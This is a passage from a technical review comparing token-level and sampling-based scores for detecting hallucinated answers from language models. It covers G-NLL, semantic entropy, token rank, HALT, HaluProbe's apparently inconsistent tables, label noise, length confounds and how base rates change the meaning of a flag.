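*MARS* (2024), a paper on weighting tokens by their importance to the meaning, points out that length-normalised scores don't form a probability distribution. If a model has four possible answers, each two tokens long with a joint probability of 0.25, their normalised scores are 0.50 each and add up to 2. This doesn't matter for ranking answers, but the score can't be read as the chance of producing an answer, let alone the chance that the answer is right.

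Whether to normalise also depends on the method. In the experiment by Aichberger and colleagues, normalisation improved the scores of entropies computed from ten samples, from 0.677 to 0.689 for ordinary entropy and from 0.690 to 0.703 for semantic entropy, possibly because long samples otherwise contribute more to the average. Both normalised and unnormalised forms remain in use as baselines. *LProp* (2026), which estimates the uncertainty of AI agents, includes the plain sum for a single answer and a normalised entropy over several.

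### When one answer has several wordings

A second problem affects both forms of the joint probability: the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30, "It's Canberra" 0.28 and "The capital is Canberra" 0.22. Together these correct answers have a probability of 0.80, but greedy decoding writes only one of them, with a joint probability of at most 0.30. If the model gives a wrong answer to another question a probability of 0.45 in a single wording, that answer has the higher joint probability and so looks safer than the correct one.

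Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this effect and studied it in multiple-choice questions. In one question, a human wants to submerge himself in water and needs to know what to use. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but "Puddle" can score higher because a model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which means nearly the same thing as the correct option and isn't on the list. GPT-3 also correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but switched to "Canada" when the correct option was written as "U.S. of A."

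Their correction divides the probability of each option by its probability without the question:

score = p(answer | question) / p(answer | a short generic prompt)

The generic prompt might be "the answer is:". Suppose the correct option, "Whirlpool bath", has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic prompt, while "Puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0004. The question makes "Whirlpool bath" 100 times as likely and "Puddle" only 10 times as likely, so "Whirlpool bath" ranks first even though it is less probable than "Puddle" after the question.

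With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier questions in ARC, another science set. Holtzman and colleagues tested it for choosing among listed options, and it may not work as a risk score for free text.

Competition between wordings doesn't always change which option has the highest probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that it can't change the top option if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. This condition does little to help an error detector, because a detector compares answers to different questions. A correct answer can lose 0.50 of its probability to other wordings and remain the model's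 first choice, but still fall below the detector's threshold.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues proposed computing the entropy over meanings instead of wordings. Their example is a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (0.5), "Rome" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the ordinary entropy is still 0.94. But the first two answers then share a meaning, whose total probability is 0.9, so the entropy over meanings is 0.33.

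The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question and record their probabilities.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model judges with the question as context.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

The results below for the Canberra example use the full distributions. To complete these, we give the first question one other answer, with probability 0.20, and the second question two others, with different meanings and probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25. For G-NLL, we assume that greedy decoding finds the most likely wording.

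| Score (higher means riskier) | Right answer in three wordings | Wrong answer in one wording |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Entropy over wordings | 1.37 | 1.07 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 1.07 |

Only semantic entropy ranks the wrong answer as riskier. One could also apply the zero-one score to meanings and use the probability of the most likely group, which is 0.80 for the right answer and 0.45 for the wrong one. Aichberger and colleagues derive this measure in an appendix but don't test it. It requires several samples, so it doesn't save computation compared with semantic entropy.

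Generating the samples takes most of the computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions could take 90 judgements. But a new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group, so 18 judgements are enough if all ten answers mean the same thing. The judging model in the original paper had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with up to 30 billion in the models that generated the answers. On 300 hand-labelled examples from two question sets, it was correct about 93% of the time for one set and 96% for the other.

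With the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, Kuhn and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the different meanings among ten samples gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model's sampled answers had an average of 1.89 different meanings for questions it answered correctly and 3.89 for questions it got wrong.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ran a larger test with full-sentence answers from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on five question sets. They aimed to detect what they call confabulations, which are false answers that change arbitrarily when the model answers again. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy with length normalisation. The discrete version of semantic entropy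 performed about as well, and it works with models whose providers return no log-probabilities.

This result doesn't show that semantic entropy beats the joint probability, because neither of the two semantic entropy papers included a single-answer score among its baselines, as Aichberger and colleagues point out. When they made the comparison, G-NLL was slightly ahead, and discrete semantic entropy reached only 0.606 on sentences. The studies used different models, question sets and judges, so it is hard to say why the figures are so far apart. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) found a similar spread with one small Llama model, for which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.769 on one benchmark and 0.540 on another.

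The comparison also casts doubt on the idea that G-NLL does poorly on sentences because their probability is split among more possible wordings than a bare name has. Discrete semantic entropy groups those wordings together, yet with the same judge its performance also fell by about 0.10 between short phrases and sentences. Either the grouping worked badly on sentences, or something else made their errors harder to detect, such as additional claims or mistakes by the judge.

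Grouping can go wrong. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation, although ordinary entropy did not. Whether a year and an exact date count as the same answer depends on what the user wanted to know.

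Semantic entropy shares G-NLL's main omission, which is uncertainty about the model's parameters. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy measures uncertainty only under one given set of parameters. As a result, several models can each have a semantic entropy near zero while giving different answers, as *CoE* (2026) describes.

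Semantic entropy needs extra steps for long texts, because two paragraphs rarely imply each other completely. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4. For each claim, a language model wrote questions to which the claim could be the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. A claim's risk score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but it takes more computation as the text gets longer. With two questions per claim, a biography with seven claims requires 42 additional answers, while G-NLL requires none.

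## Using the maximum token rank, and how the three statistics compare

The minimum and joint probabilities ignore the alternatives to each written token. A token with a probability of 0.08 might be the second choice in a peaked distribution, where the first choice has 0.90, or the sixth choice in a flat one, where five others have 0.10 each. Of the three statistics, only the rank distinguishes these cases. *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison, treating the flat case as general uncertainty and the peaked one as strong evidence against the token.

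The maximum rank nevertheless counts the flat case as riskier, because it gives more weight to steps with many comparable options. It is also unstable when those options are close together. If 50 towns each have a probability of about 0.02, differences in the fourth decimal place decide which town has rank 1 and which has rank 50, while the minimum token probability is about 0.02 for all of them. Some differences between distributions don't affect the rank at all. In an example from Bar-Shalom and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.50 has rank 1 whether it has a single competitor at 0.50 or many at 0.01.

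Rank should therefore be more useful together with the probability than alone, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues combine the two in a detector called LOS-Net. At each step, this small transformer receives a sorted list of the highest probabilities and an encoding of the written token:

p × r × w₁ + p × w₂

Here p is the token's probability, r is its rank rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and w₁ and w₂ are lists of learned weights. If the rescaling is linear over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ranks 2 and 6 differ by only 0.00016 in r, so the encoding would hardly distinguish the two tokens with probability 0.08. In some tests of whether a text was in a model's training data, the team instead used a table with a separate learned entry for each rank, which avoids this problem. LOS-Net beat the detectors the team compared it with, but because it also receives the sorted probabilities, its lead doesn't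 show how much the rank contributes.

### Rank as a sign of machine-written text

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) used ranks to distinguish machine-written from human-written text. It sorted words into four bands: the top 10 predictions, the top 100, the top 1,000 and the rest. The share of words in each band gave an area under the curve of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the average probability, because words outside the top 100 were about 2.4 times as common in the human texts.

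Gehrmann and colleagues try to detect whether a machine wrote a text, and they explicitly separate this task from detecting misinformation. A hallucination detector usually has to compare true and false answers by the same model, so differences between human and machine writing don't help. High ranks in their work also indicate a human author. In one of their machine-written samples, a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, no word ranked outside the top 1,000. A *New York Times* article had many more words in the two bands for the least likely words. A detector that treated high ranks as a warning would therefore have rated the newspaper article as more likely to contain errors than the unicorn story.

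### All three statistics on the same answers

Wang and colleagues at ByteDance made the most direct comparison of the three statistics, using their HaluProbe framework. Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B answered questions from HaluEval and summarised news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Another language model labelled hallucinations in each response by comparing it with a reference answer or the source article. Llama and Vicuna seem to have written the responses themselves, because the labelling prompt refers to the target model's response and the number of hallucinations differs between the two models.

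The team trained a detector on one feature at a time, using the layer-by-layer versions of the three statistics. The strongest competing feature was the lookback ratio, the share of a model's attention that goes to earlier tokens. Attention is how a transformer weighs the other tokens in the text. Each cell below gives the accuracy, followed in brackets by the share of hallucinations the detector caught and the share of factual responses it passed.

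| Feature | Llama-2, HaluEval | Llama-2, summaries | Vicuna, HaluEval | Vicuna, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token rank | 0.53 (0.31, 0.74) | 0.60 (0.60, 0.60) | 0.55 (0.34, 0.74) | 0.66 (0.67, 0.65) |
| Minimum token probability | 0.54 (0.64, 0.44) | 0.58 (0.63, 0.57) | 0.59 (0.64, 0.51) | 0.61 (0.62, 0.58) |
| Joint probability | 0.54 (0.72, 0.37) | 0.63 (0.50, 0.67) | 0.63 (0.72, 0.45) | 0.67 (0.57, 0.72) |
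| Lookback ratio | 0.75 (0.75, 0.74) | 0.83 (0.77, 0.84) | 0.82 (0.83, 0.84) | 0.87 (0.81, 0.88) |

On HaluEval, the rank missed about two thirds of the hallucinations. The joint probability caught 72% of them, but it also flagged more than half of the factual answers. These opposite failures may only reflect the classifier's threshold. Averaging the two figures in brackets gives a fairer comparison, because the result doesn't depend on how many responses were hallucinated, and guessing gives 0.50. Over the four columns, this average is 0.58 for both the rank and the minimum probability, 0.59 for the joint probability and 0.81 for the lookback ratio. The differences between the three statistics are too small to show which is best.

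All three statistics separated hallucinated from factual responses better on summaries than on questions. Hallucinated summaries had lower minimum probabilities and higher maximum ranks than factual ones, and in the later layers they also had lower joint probabilities. On HaluEval, the minimum probability was only slightly lower for hallucinations, and the other two statistics were nearly the same for both groups. Wang and colleagues also plotted individual responses for the layers that seemed to separate the groups best. The averages were far apart, but many hallucinated responses had the same values as factual ones.

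Another experiment supplied the answers to HaluEval questions as retrieved text and compared the models' correct responses with those they gave unaided. The joint probability rose with the retrieved text, especially in later layers, but the minimum probability and the maximum rank hardly changed. This may be because the least likely token in a correct response often reflects a choice of wording, which the retrieved answer doesn't determine. A measure of doubt about the facts should change when the model is given the answer, so this result slightly favours the joint probability.

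### Results on a different dataset

A detector is of little use if it only works on text like its training data. The accuracies below are for Llama-2, with the training data named before the test data.

| Feature | Summaries, then HaluEval | Summaries, then Natural Questions | HaluEval, then summaries | HaluEval, then Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token rank | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
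| Minimum token probability | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Joint probability | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Most of the lookback ratio's advantage disappears here. After training on summaries, the ratio scores 0.83 on other summaries but only 0.54 on HaluEval, slightly below the joint probability. On Natural Questions, the joint probability has an accuracy of 0.61, the same as a detector that passed every answer, since Wang and colleagues counted 1,627 of Llama-2's 2,655 answers as factual. They nevertheless describe the transfer from summaries to Natural Questions as strong for both of these features.

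### Errors in the HaluProbe tables

The table of transfer results also has rows for Vicuna, but all 60 figures are identical to those for Llama-2. They contradict the paper's main results, which give Vicuna's accuracy on summaries with the joint probability as 0.67 rather than 0.63. Presumably someone copied the Llama-2 rows by mistake, so the paper has usable transfer results for one model at most.

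Several accuracies in the main table don't fit the other figures either. Accuracy is an average of the two shares in brackets, weighted by the number of hallucinated and factual responses. The paper counts 2,368 hallucinated and 7,632 factual responses for Llama-2 on HaluEval. For the maximum rank, the accuracy should then be

0.24 × 0.31 + 0.76 × 0.74 = 0.64

The reported figure is 0.53. The paper lists the summaries as 508 hallucinated and 492 factual, but the Llama-2 accuracies would roughly fit if it had swapped these class sizes with HaluEval's. In that case about 76% of Llama-2's summaries were factual, and passing every summary would give an accuracy of 0.76, well above all three statistics. The joint probability's lead on these summaries, 0.63 against 0.60 and 0.58, would then come from passing more of the factual ones, and it disappears when both classes count equally.

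No class sizes fit the Vicuna results. On HaluEval, the accuracy for the joint probability implies that about two thirds of the answers were hallucinated, while the accuracy for the rank implies slightly less than half. The paper's own count gives 38%. Three accuracies for other features are impossible with any class sizes because they fall outside the range between their two shares. For example, the lookback ratio has an accuracy of 0.82 on HaluEval, but shares of 0.83 and 0.84.

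The paper also doesn't name the classifier, the model that labelled the responses, or the decoding method, all of which are needed to repeat the experiment. If the models decoded greedily, every token had rank 1 at the last layer, so only the earlier layers could contribute to the result for rank.

It is also unclear whether the features covered whole answers. In a separate test with all its features, HaluProbe's accuracy was only 0.51 or 0.52 when it aggregated over all of a response's tokens, but 0.85 to 0.89 with overlapping four-token windows. The lookback ratio alone reached at least 0.75 in the main table, so that table probably used windows or some other selection of tokens. A maximum rank over four tokens is a different statistic from a maximum over the whole answer, and it avoids much of the problem with length.

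Wang and colleagues promise to publish their code once the paper is accepted, and they postpone discussing computing times until the data are final. The code or a corrected version of the paper could resolve these problems. Until then, the tables are weak evidence that each statistic does slightly better than guessing, and they don't support ranking one above another.

### A rank computed from twenty log-probabilities

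In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) use a version of the rank that suits commercial interfaces, which often return at most 20 log-probabilities per token. They count how many of the 19 most likely alternatives are more likely than the written token, and add one. "Sydney" would still have a value of 2. The highest possible value is 20, which means the token's actual rank is 20 or worse.

HALT is a small neural network that receives this rank for every token, along with the 20 log-probabilities and four other features:

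- the average of the 20 log-probabilities
- the entropy over all 20 tokens
- the entropy over the 19 alternatives
- the change, since the previous token, in the uncertainty between the written token and its strongest alternative

The network processes the whole sequence in both directions and produces one score for the response. Unlike the three statistics, this score can depend on the order of the values, so it can reflect patterns such as a sudden loss of confidence halfway through.

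Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 labelled responses and tested it on 8,114 others, covering ten kinds of task. Their main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinated responses and the F1 for correct ones. They then removed one feature at a time and retrained the network. In the version of February 2026, the results with Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Feature removed | Macro-F1, average of ten tasks | Macro-F1, overall |
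|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.670 |
| Average log-probability | 0.600 | 0.657 |
| Entropy over all 20 tokens | 0.598 | 0.665 |
| Rank | 0.595 | 0.654 |
| Change in uncertainty | 0.574 | 0.646 |
| Entropy over the alternatives | 0.568 | 0.647 |

Removing the rank lowered the average by 0.035 and the overall figure by 0.016, the third-largest drop on both measures. But the network still had the log-probabilities of the written token and its alternatives, from which it could compute the rank. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of supplying the rank directly, which may be smaller than the benefit of the information itself.

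The loss might also be partly noise. The table gives one figure per variant, with no margin of error. In another experiment, giving the network 15 log-probabilities per token instead of 10 lowered the average macro-F1 from 0.604 to 0.582. Since the score can fall by 0.022 when the network gets more information, a loss of 0.035 isn't firm evidence that the rank helps.

The same experiment gives better evidence for using the alternatives in general. The average was 0.546 with one log-probability per token and 0.630 with 20. The network still scored 0.595 without the ready-made count, so most of this gain must come from something else.

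Shapiro and colleagues also describe a test that is much closer to using the maximum token rank. They reduced each feature to a single number per response, using the maximum for rank and the mean for the others, and chose a threshold on separate data. They report results for perplexity, the two entropies and the change in uncertainty, but not for rank.

### How well HALT works overall

HALT did better overall than LettuceDetect, a detector about 30 times larger that reads the text itself. HALT's average macro-F1 was 0.630 against 0.485, and its average AUROC was 0.700 against 0.591. LettuceDetect was better on question answering and on texts written from tables. On RAGTruth, which supplied LettuceDetect's training data, LettuceDetect had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.707 for HALT.

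Perplexity's average macro-F1 was only 0.341, worse than the 0.479 for random labels. Macro-F1 exaggerates HALT's advantage over perplexity because it depends on the threshold. On RAGTruth, perplexity had a macro-F1 of 0.260 against HALT's 0.657, but their AUROCs were much closer, at 0.630 and 0.707. Perplexity's F1 was 0.518 for hallucinated responses, which implies an F1 close to zero for correct ones, so nearly every response must have been classified as hallucinated at the threshold used.

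Shapiro and colleagues obtained the log-probabilities behind HALT's ranks by running finished responses through Llama 3.1. The model can't have written those responses, because the source datasets are older than it is.

HALT's performance depends heavily on the reading model. On tasks that were not in the training data, such as counting the objects in a list, it had a macro-F1 of 0.768 with log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B but 0.327 with those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Part of this gap may be due to tuning, since the team chose the training settings for the Llama version and reused them for Qwen. A larger reading model, Llama 3.1 70B, didn't help. Its average over all ten tasks was 0.595, again without separate tuning.

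About 46% of HALT's training responses come from HaluEval, so HALT may have learned the same dataset artefacts that the classifiers in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* seem to have used. Its results on tasks outside the training data are better evidence, but even with Llama they range from 0.477 on code to 0.769 on world-knowledge questions.

### How the three compare

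Few other published tests examine the maximum rank separately. It isn't among the four features in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* or the signals that Snel and Oh list for their comparison of tokens. The evidence for it therefore comes mostly from HaluProbe's unreliable tables and a modest loss in the HALT experiment. The evidence for the other two statistics is stronger, though it comes mainly from short answers.

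The table below assumes that each statistic covers a whole answer and uses the model's final output. The AUROCs for the minimum come from the earlier comparisons by Qiao and colleagues, and those for the joint probability come from the earlier comparisons by Aichberger and colleagues, so the two columns may differ because the models, questions and labels differ.

| | Minimum token probability | Maximum token rank | Joint probability |
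|---|---|---|---|
| Input needed | Log-probability of each written token | All logits at each step, or a short list that caps the rank | Log-probability of each written token |
| Sensitivity to length | High: can only fall as tokens are added | High under sampling: can only rise; always 1 under greedy decoding | Very high: falls with nearly every token unless normalised |
| Typical false alarm | A correct but rare name, or an unusual opening word | A harmless word sampled from many similar options | A long true answer, or one with many possible wordings |
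| Strength of evidence | Moderate on question answering (average AUROC 0.752); poor on long responses labelled by people (0.428 and 0.490) | Weak: accuracies of 0.53 to 0.66 from Wang and colleagues, and one indirect test by Shapiro and colleagues | Moderate on short phrases (0.720 with a model as judge); weak on full sentences (0.617) |

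## Testing a score and setting a threshold

In the comparisons above, the AUROC of the minimum token probability ranged from 0.43 to 0.89, depending on the model, the questions and the labels. A published figure is therefore a poor guide to how a score will perform in a new product. Someone who wants to rely on a score has to test it on their own model and task:

1. Collect questions like those that real users ask. Have the intended model answer them with the same prompt, decoding settings and interface as the product, and keep the log-probabilities.
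2. Label each answer true or false.
3. Compute the score for each answer, and record the answer's length in tokens.
4. Split the answers into two sets. Use the first to compare scores and choose a threshold.
5. On the second set, measure the share of false answers that the threshold catches and the share of true answers that it flags.
6. Repeat the test after any change of model, prompt or settings.

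The second set matters because a threshold chosen to fit one set of answers will look better on that set than on new ones. The number of false answers limits the precision of the test more than the total number of answers does. If a threshold catches 70% of the false answers, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 false answers and about 20 points with 20.

The same is true of the AUROC. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, gives a 95% interval of 0.813 to 0.849 for perplexity on 1,964 TriviaQA answers. On 33 programming answers, the interval is 0.296 to 0.774.

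### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels lower the measured AUROC even if the mistakes are random. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for labels that are each wrong with probability p, whatever the answer's score:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If half the answers are false and 10% of the labels are wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 would shrink to 0.74. The loss is greater when false answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are false and the labeller gets 10% of each group wrong. It labels 90 false answers as false, but it also labels 90 true answers as false. Half of the answers labelled false are then true, and the measured AUROC drops to 0.65.

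Random labelling mistakes pull every score's result towards 0.5, so in a large test they don't favour one score over another, but mistakes that depend on the answer can. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight uncertainty scores, including joint probability and perplexity, with four models on four question sets. They labelled the same answers in seven ways, and the ranking of the scores changed with the labelling rule.

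Four people labeled each of 450 answers so that the rules could be checked against human judgment. Language models acting as judges agreed best with the people. Rules based on word overlap or embedding similarity mostly did poorly, partly because they need a cut-off. For ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, published studies have used cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0. The best value depends on the task and on how wordy the answers are, and a bad one can give nearly every answer the same label. The version of ROUGE-L that measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer came closest to the judges, but a model can score well on it by listing several wrong answers alongside the right one.

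Someone could exploit this disagreement to make their preferred score look good. Ielanskyi and colleagues tried this with 14 scores, including minimum token probability and joint probability but not maximum rank. They counted how often each score ranked in the top three, first with results averaged over several judging models and then with the labelling rule that suited it best.

| Score | Top three, averaged judges | Top three, most favourable rule |
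|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Joint probability (G-NLL) | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |

The minimum token probability gained the most of the 14 scores. When the judges' ratings were averaged, it ranked in the top three less often than answer length did, and less often than the 21% expected from a random order. This weakens the case for the minimum, because Qiao and colleagues got their favourable results with labels based on embedding similarity. The joint probability did better, but Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, who proposed G-NLL, also worked on this study, so an independent replication would be useful.

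A judging model may change its label when the prompt changes, or on a second run. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge the standard deviation of a measured AUROC can reach 0.04. That gives a margin of about 0.08 either way, more than the gap between many of the scores in this literature. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. They compute the AUROC for each judge and average the results. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task. They also warn against using one model both as the judge and as part of the score, since its mistakes could then make the score look better than it is.

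Some tasks need no judge. For example, unit tests can check generated code, and their results don't depend on anyone's choice of cut-off. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that G-NLL seemed to do well on longer code outputs.

One simple check on a labeller is whether a model's accuracy, based on its labels, is believable. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) used a word-overlap rule to label answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong. The rule marked 59.5% and 62.0% of answers from two 3-billion-parameter models as correct, although published accuracies for such models are below 30%. With these labels, the study's four detectors had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59, compared with 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA.

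Mittal and Mittal blame the labeller rather than the detectors. The labeller is probably part of the explanation, but TruthfulQA may be hard for detectors whichever labeller is used. Li and colleagues used labels from a judging model and tested one of the same two models, Llama 3.2 3B, and perplexity still had an AUROC of only 0.558 on TruthfulQA.

### Checking for an effect of length

Word-overlap labels can make the joint probability look better than it is, since both tend to penalise long answers. Santilli and colleagues tested for this by using answer length alone as a score. Length was competitive with the uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but it came last when they came from a judging model.

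They suggest that this effect inflated the joint probability's ranking in the evaluation published with *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software framework that collects uncertainty scores for language models. That evaluation used both kinds of unreliable labels.

For example, suppose a labelling rule marks 10 of 100 short answers and 40 of 100 long answers as false. A score that only distinguishes long answers from short ones then has an AUROC of 0.70 on all 200 answers, but only 0.50 within each group.

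This suggests two checks. The first is to compute the AUROC of length alone, which any other score should beat. The second is to compare answers of similar length, either by computing the AUROC within narrow length bands or by pairing each false answer with a true one of about the same length, as Qiao and colleagues did with responses from RAGTruth.

Length can also be a real sign of error, if people also label long answers false more often. The effect of length is still worth separating from the rest of the score, because anyone can count tokens without log-probabilities.

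### Perplexity in OpenHalDet

Tests that run many detectors on the same answers avoid some of the problems of comparing separate papers. OpenHalDet applies 16 detectors to 17 datasets, with four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. A judging model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and Li and colleagues left the abstentions out. None of the three statistics is among the 16 detectors. The nearest is perplexity, which had the following AUROCs:

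| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Answers from retrieved text | 0.708 | 0.621 | 0.690 | 0.738 |
| Summaries | 0.644 | 0.579 | 0.553 | 0.541 |
| Mathematics (2 datasets) | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.630 | 0.776 |
| Science problems | 0.645 | 0.513 | 0.648 | 0.553 |
| Code (2 datasets) | 0.638 | 0.544 | 0.578 | 0.678 |
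| Choosing and calling software tools | 0.832 | 0.658 | 0.786 | 0.799 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.692 | 0.791 | 0.599 | 0.737 |

Perplexity worked best on tool calls, with an average of 0.769 across the four models, and worst on summaries, with 0.579. Results on the same task also varied widely between models. On science problems, for example, perplexity was useful for Llama 3.1 8B but close to guessing for Llama 3.2 3B.

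Results also vary within the question-answering row. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.910 on TriviaQA but 0.616 on TruthfulQA. Using a much larger model did not help. On seven datasets that Li and colleagues also ran with Llama 3.3 70B, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.739 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Perplexity ranked fifth, with an average score of 0.682 across all 17 datasets and the four smaller models. The top three methods, SAPLMA (0.755), MIND (0.753) and PRISM (0.721), are classifiers that use the model's hidden states. Li and colleagues trained these classifiers on labelled answers from the same datasets, so the classifiers' lead may shrink on new kinds of text. A method that asks the model whether its own answer is correct ranked fourth, with 0.698.

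All the methods that compare five sampled answers did worse than perplexity on average, including semantic entropy, which scored 0.599. They were also slower. Most took about 440 seconds to score up to 100 answers, while perplexity took 4.5 seconds.

For Qwen3 8B, the AUROC of one sampling method, length-normalised entropy, is identical to perplexity's on 13 of the benchmark's 17 datasets. The benchmark's code uses the log-probabilities of the single answer when those of the samples are missing, which would explain the match. If so, the benchmark probably compares perplexity with itself on those 13 datasets.

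Li and colleagues also use the test data to decide whether a high or a low value of a score means risk. None of their AUROCs is below 0.5, which suggests that they reversed any score that did worse than guessing. This makes weak detectors look better than they are, especially on small datasets. With 33 answers, a third of them wrong, an uninformative score would have an average AUROC of about 0.59 after such a reversal. In real use, an engineer has to decide in advance which direction means risk.

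### LM-Polygraph and an audit of small models

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built on the LM-Polygraph framework. According to Ielanskyi and colleagues, it covers question answering, summarisation and translation, and sums up each method by its average rank. Of the three statistics, joint sequence probability was already part of the 2023 evaluation.

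Averaging ranks gives a lead of 0.001 the same weight as a lead of 0.1. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose Elo ratings instead, which chess organisations use to rate players. Each combination of model and dataset counts as a game between two scores, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one that the higher-rated score does better. Elo ratings don't reflect the size of a win either, but they can compare scores whose tests only partly overlap. In these ratings, the best score varied by task, and simple methods were often competitive, especially outside question answering. Length normalisation worsened results in nearly every setting.

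Mittal and Mittal audited models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. They compressed Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B to 4 bits per parameter and asked each model 200 TriviaQA questions. Their only likelihood score was a token margin, computed from the log-probabilities of the greedy answer and normalised by length. They did not test minimum token probability, maximum token rank or joint sequence probability.

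| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Word overlap among samples | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |
| Contradiction among samples | 0.723 | 0.856 |

Semantic entropy ranked last for one model and first for the other, and the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.80. Mittal and Mittal conclude that rankings of detectors do not carry over between models, but the evidence for this is weak. Four of the 24 possible orderings of four detectors would give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would disagree at least this strongly one time in six.

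The AUROCs are also very uncertain, because Llama answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen only 5. For semantic entropy on Llama, the 95% interval runs from 0.499 to 0.859. Part of the low accuracy may come from the labels, which are based on exact matches and word overlap. Testing a detector again on each new model is still sound advice, but the differences between models in OpenHalDet are better evidence for it.

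### How the base rate changes a flag's meaning

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are false, and a threshold flags 70% of the false answers and 20% of the true ones. It then flags 70 false answers and 180 true ones, so 28% of the 250 flagged answers are false. Of the 750 answers that pass, 30 are false, or 4%.

The 28% depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all answers that are false. If π is the base rate, s the share of false answers caught and f the share of true answers flagged, then

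share of flagged answers that are false = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here are the results for 1,000 answers with the same threshold and other base rates:

| False answers | Flagged | False among the flagged | False among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 205 | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 50 (5%) | 225 | 16% | 1.9% |
| 100 (10%) | 250 | 28% | 4.0% |
| 300 (30%) | 350 | 60% | 14% |
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 78% | 27% |

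A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than 22% of all answers are false. As models improve and fewer answers are false, a larger share of the flags raised at the same threshold are false alarms. A test set with equal numbers of true and false answers is convenient for measuring AUROC, but it makes the flags look far more reliable than they are.

Catching 70% of false answers while flagging 20% of true ones is also better than most published results for the three statistics. It corresponds to an AUROC of 0.83 if the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width. In the tests by Qiao and colleagues, the minimum token probability had an average AUROC of about 0.75. Under the same assumption, a score with that AUROC would flag 33% of the true answers in order to catch 70% of the false ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers were false, the threshold would flag about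 370 answers, and only 19% of those would be false.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

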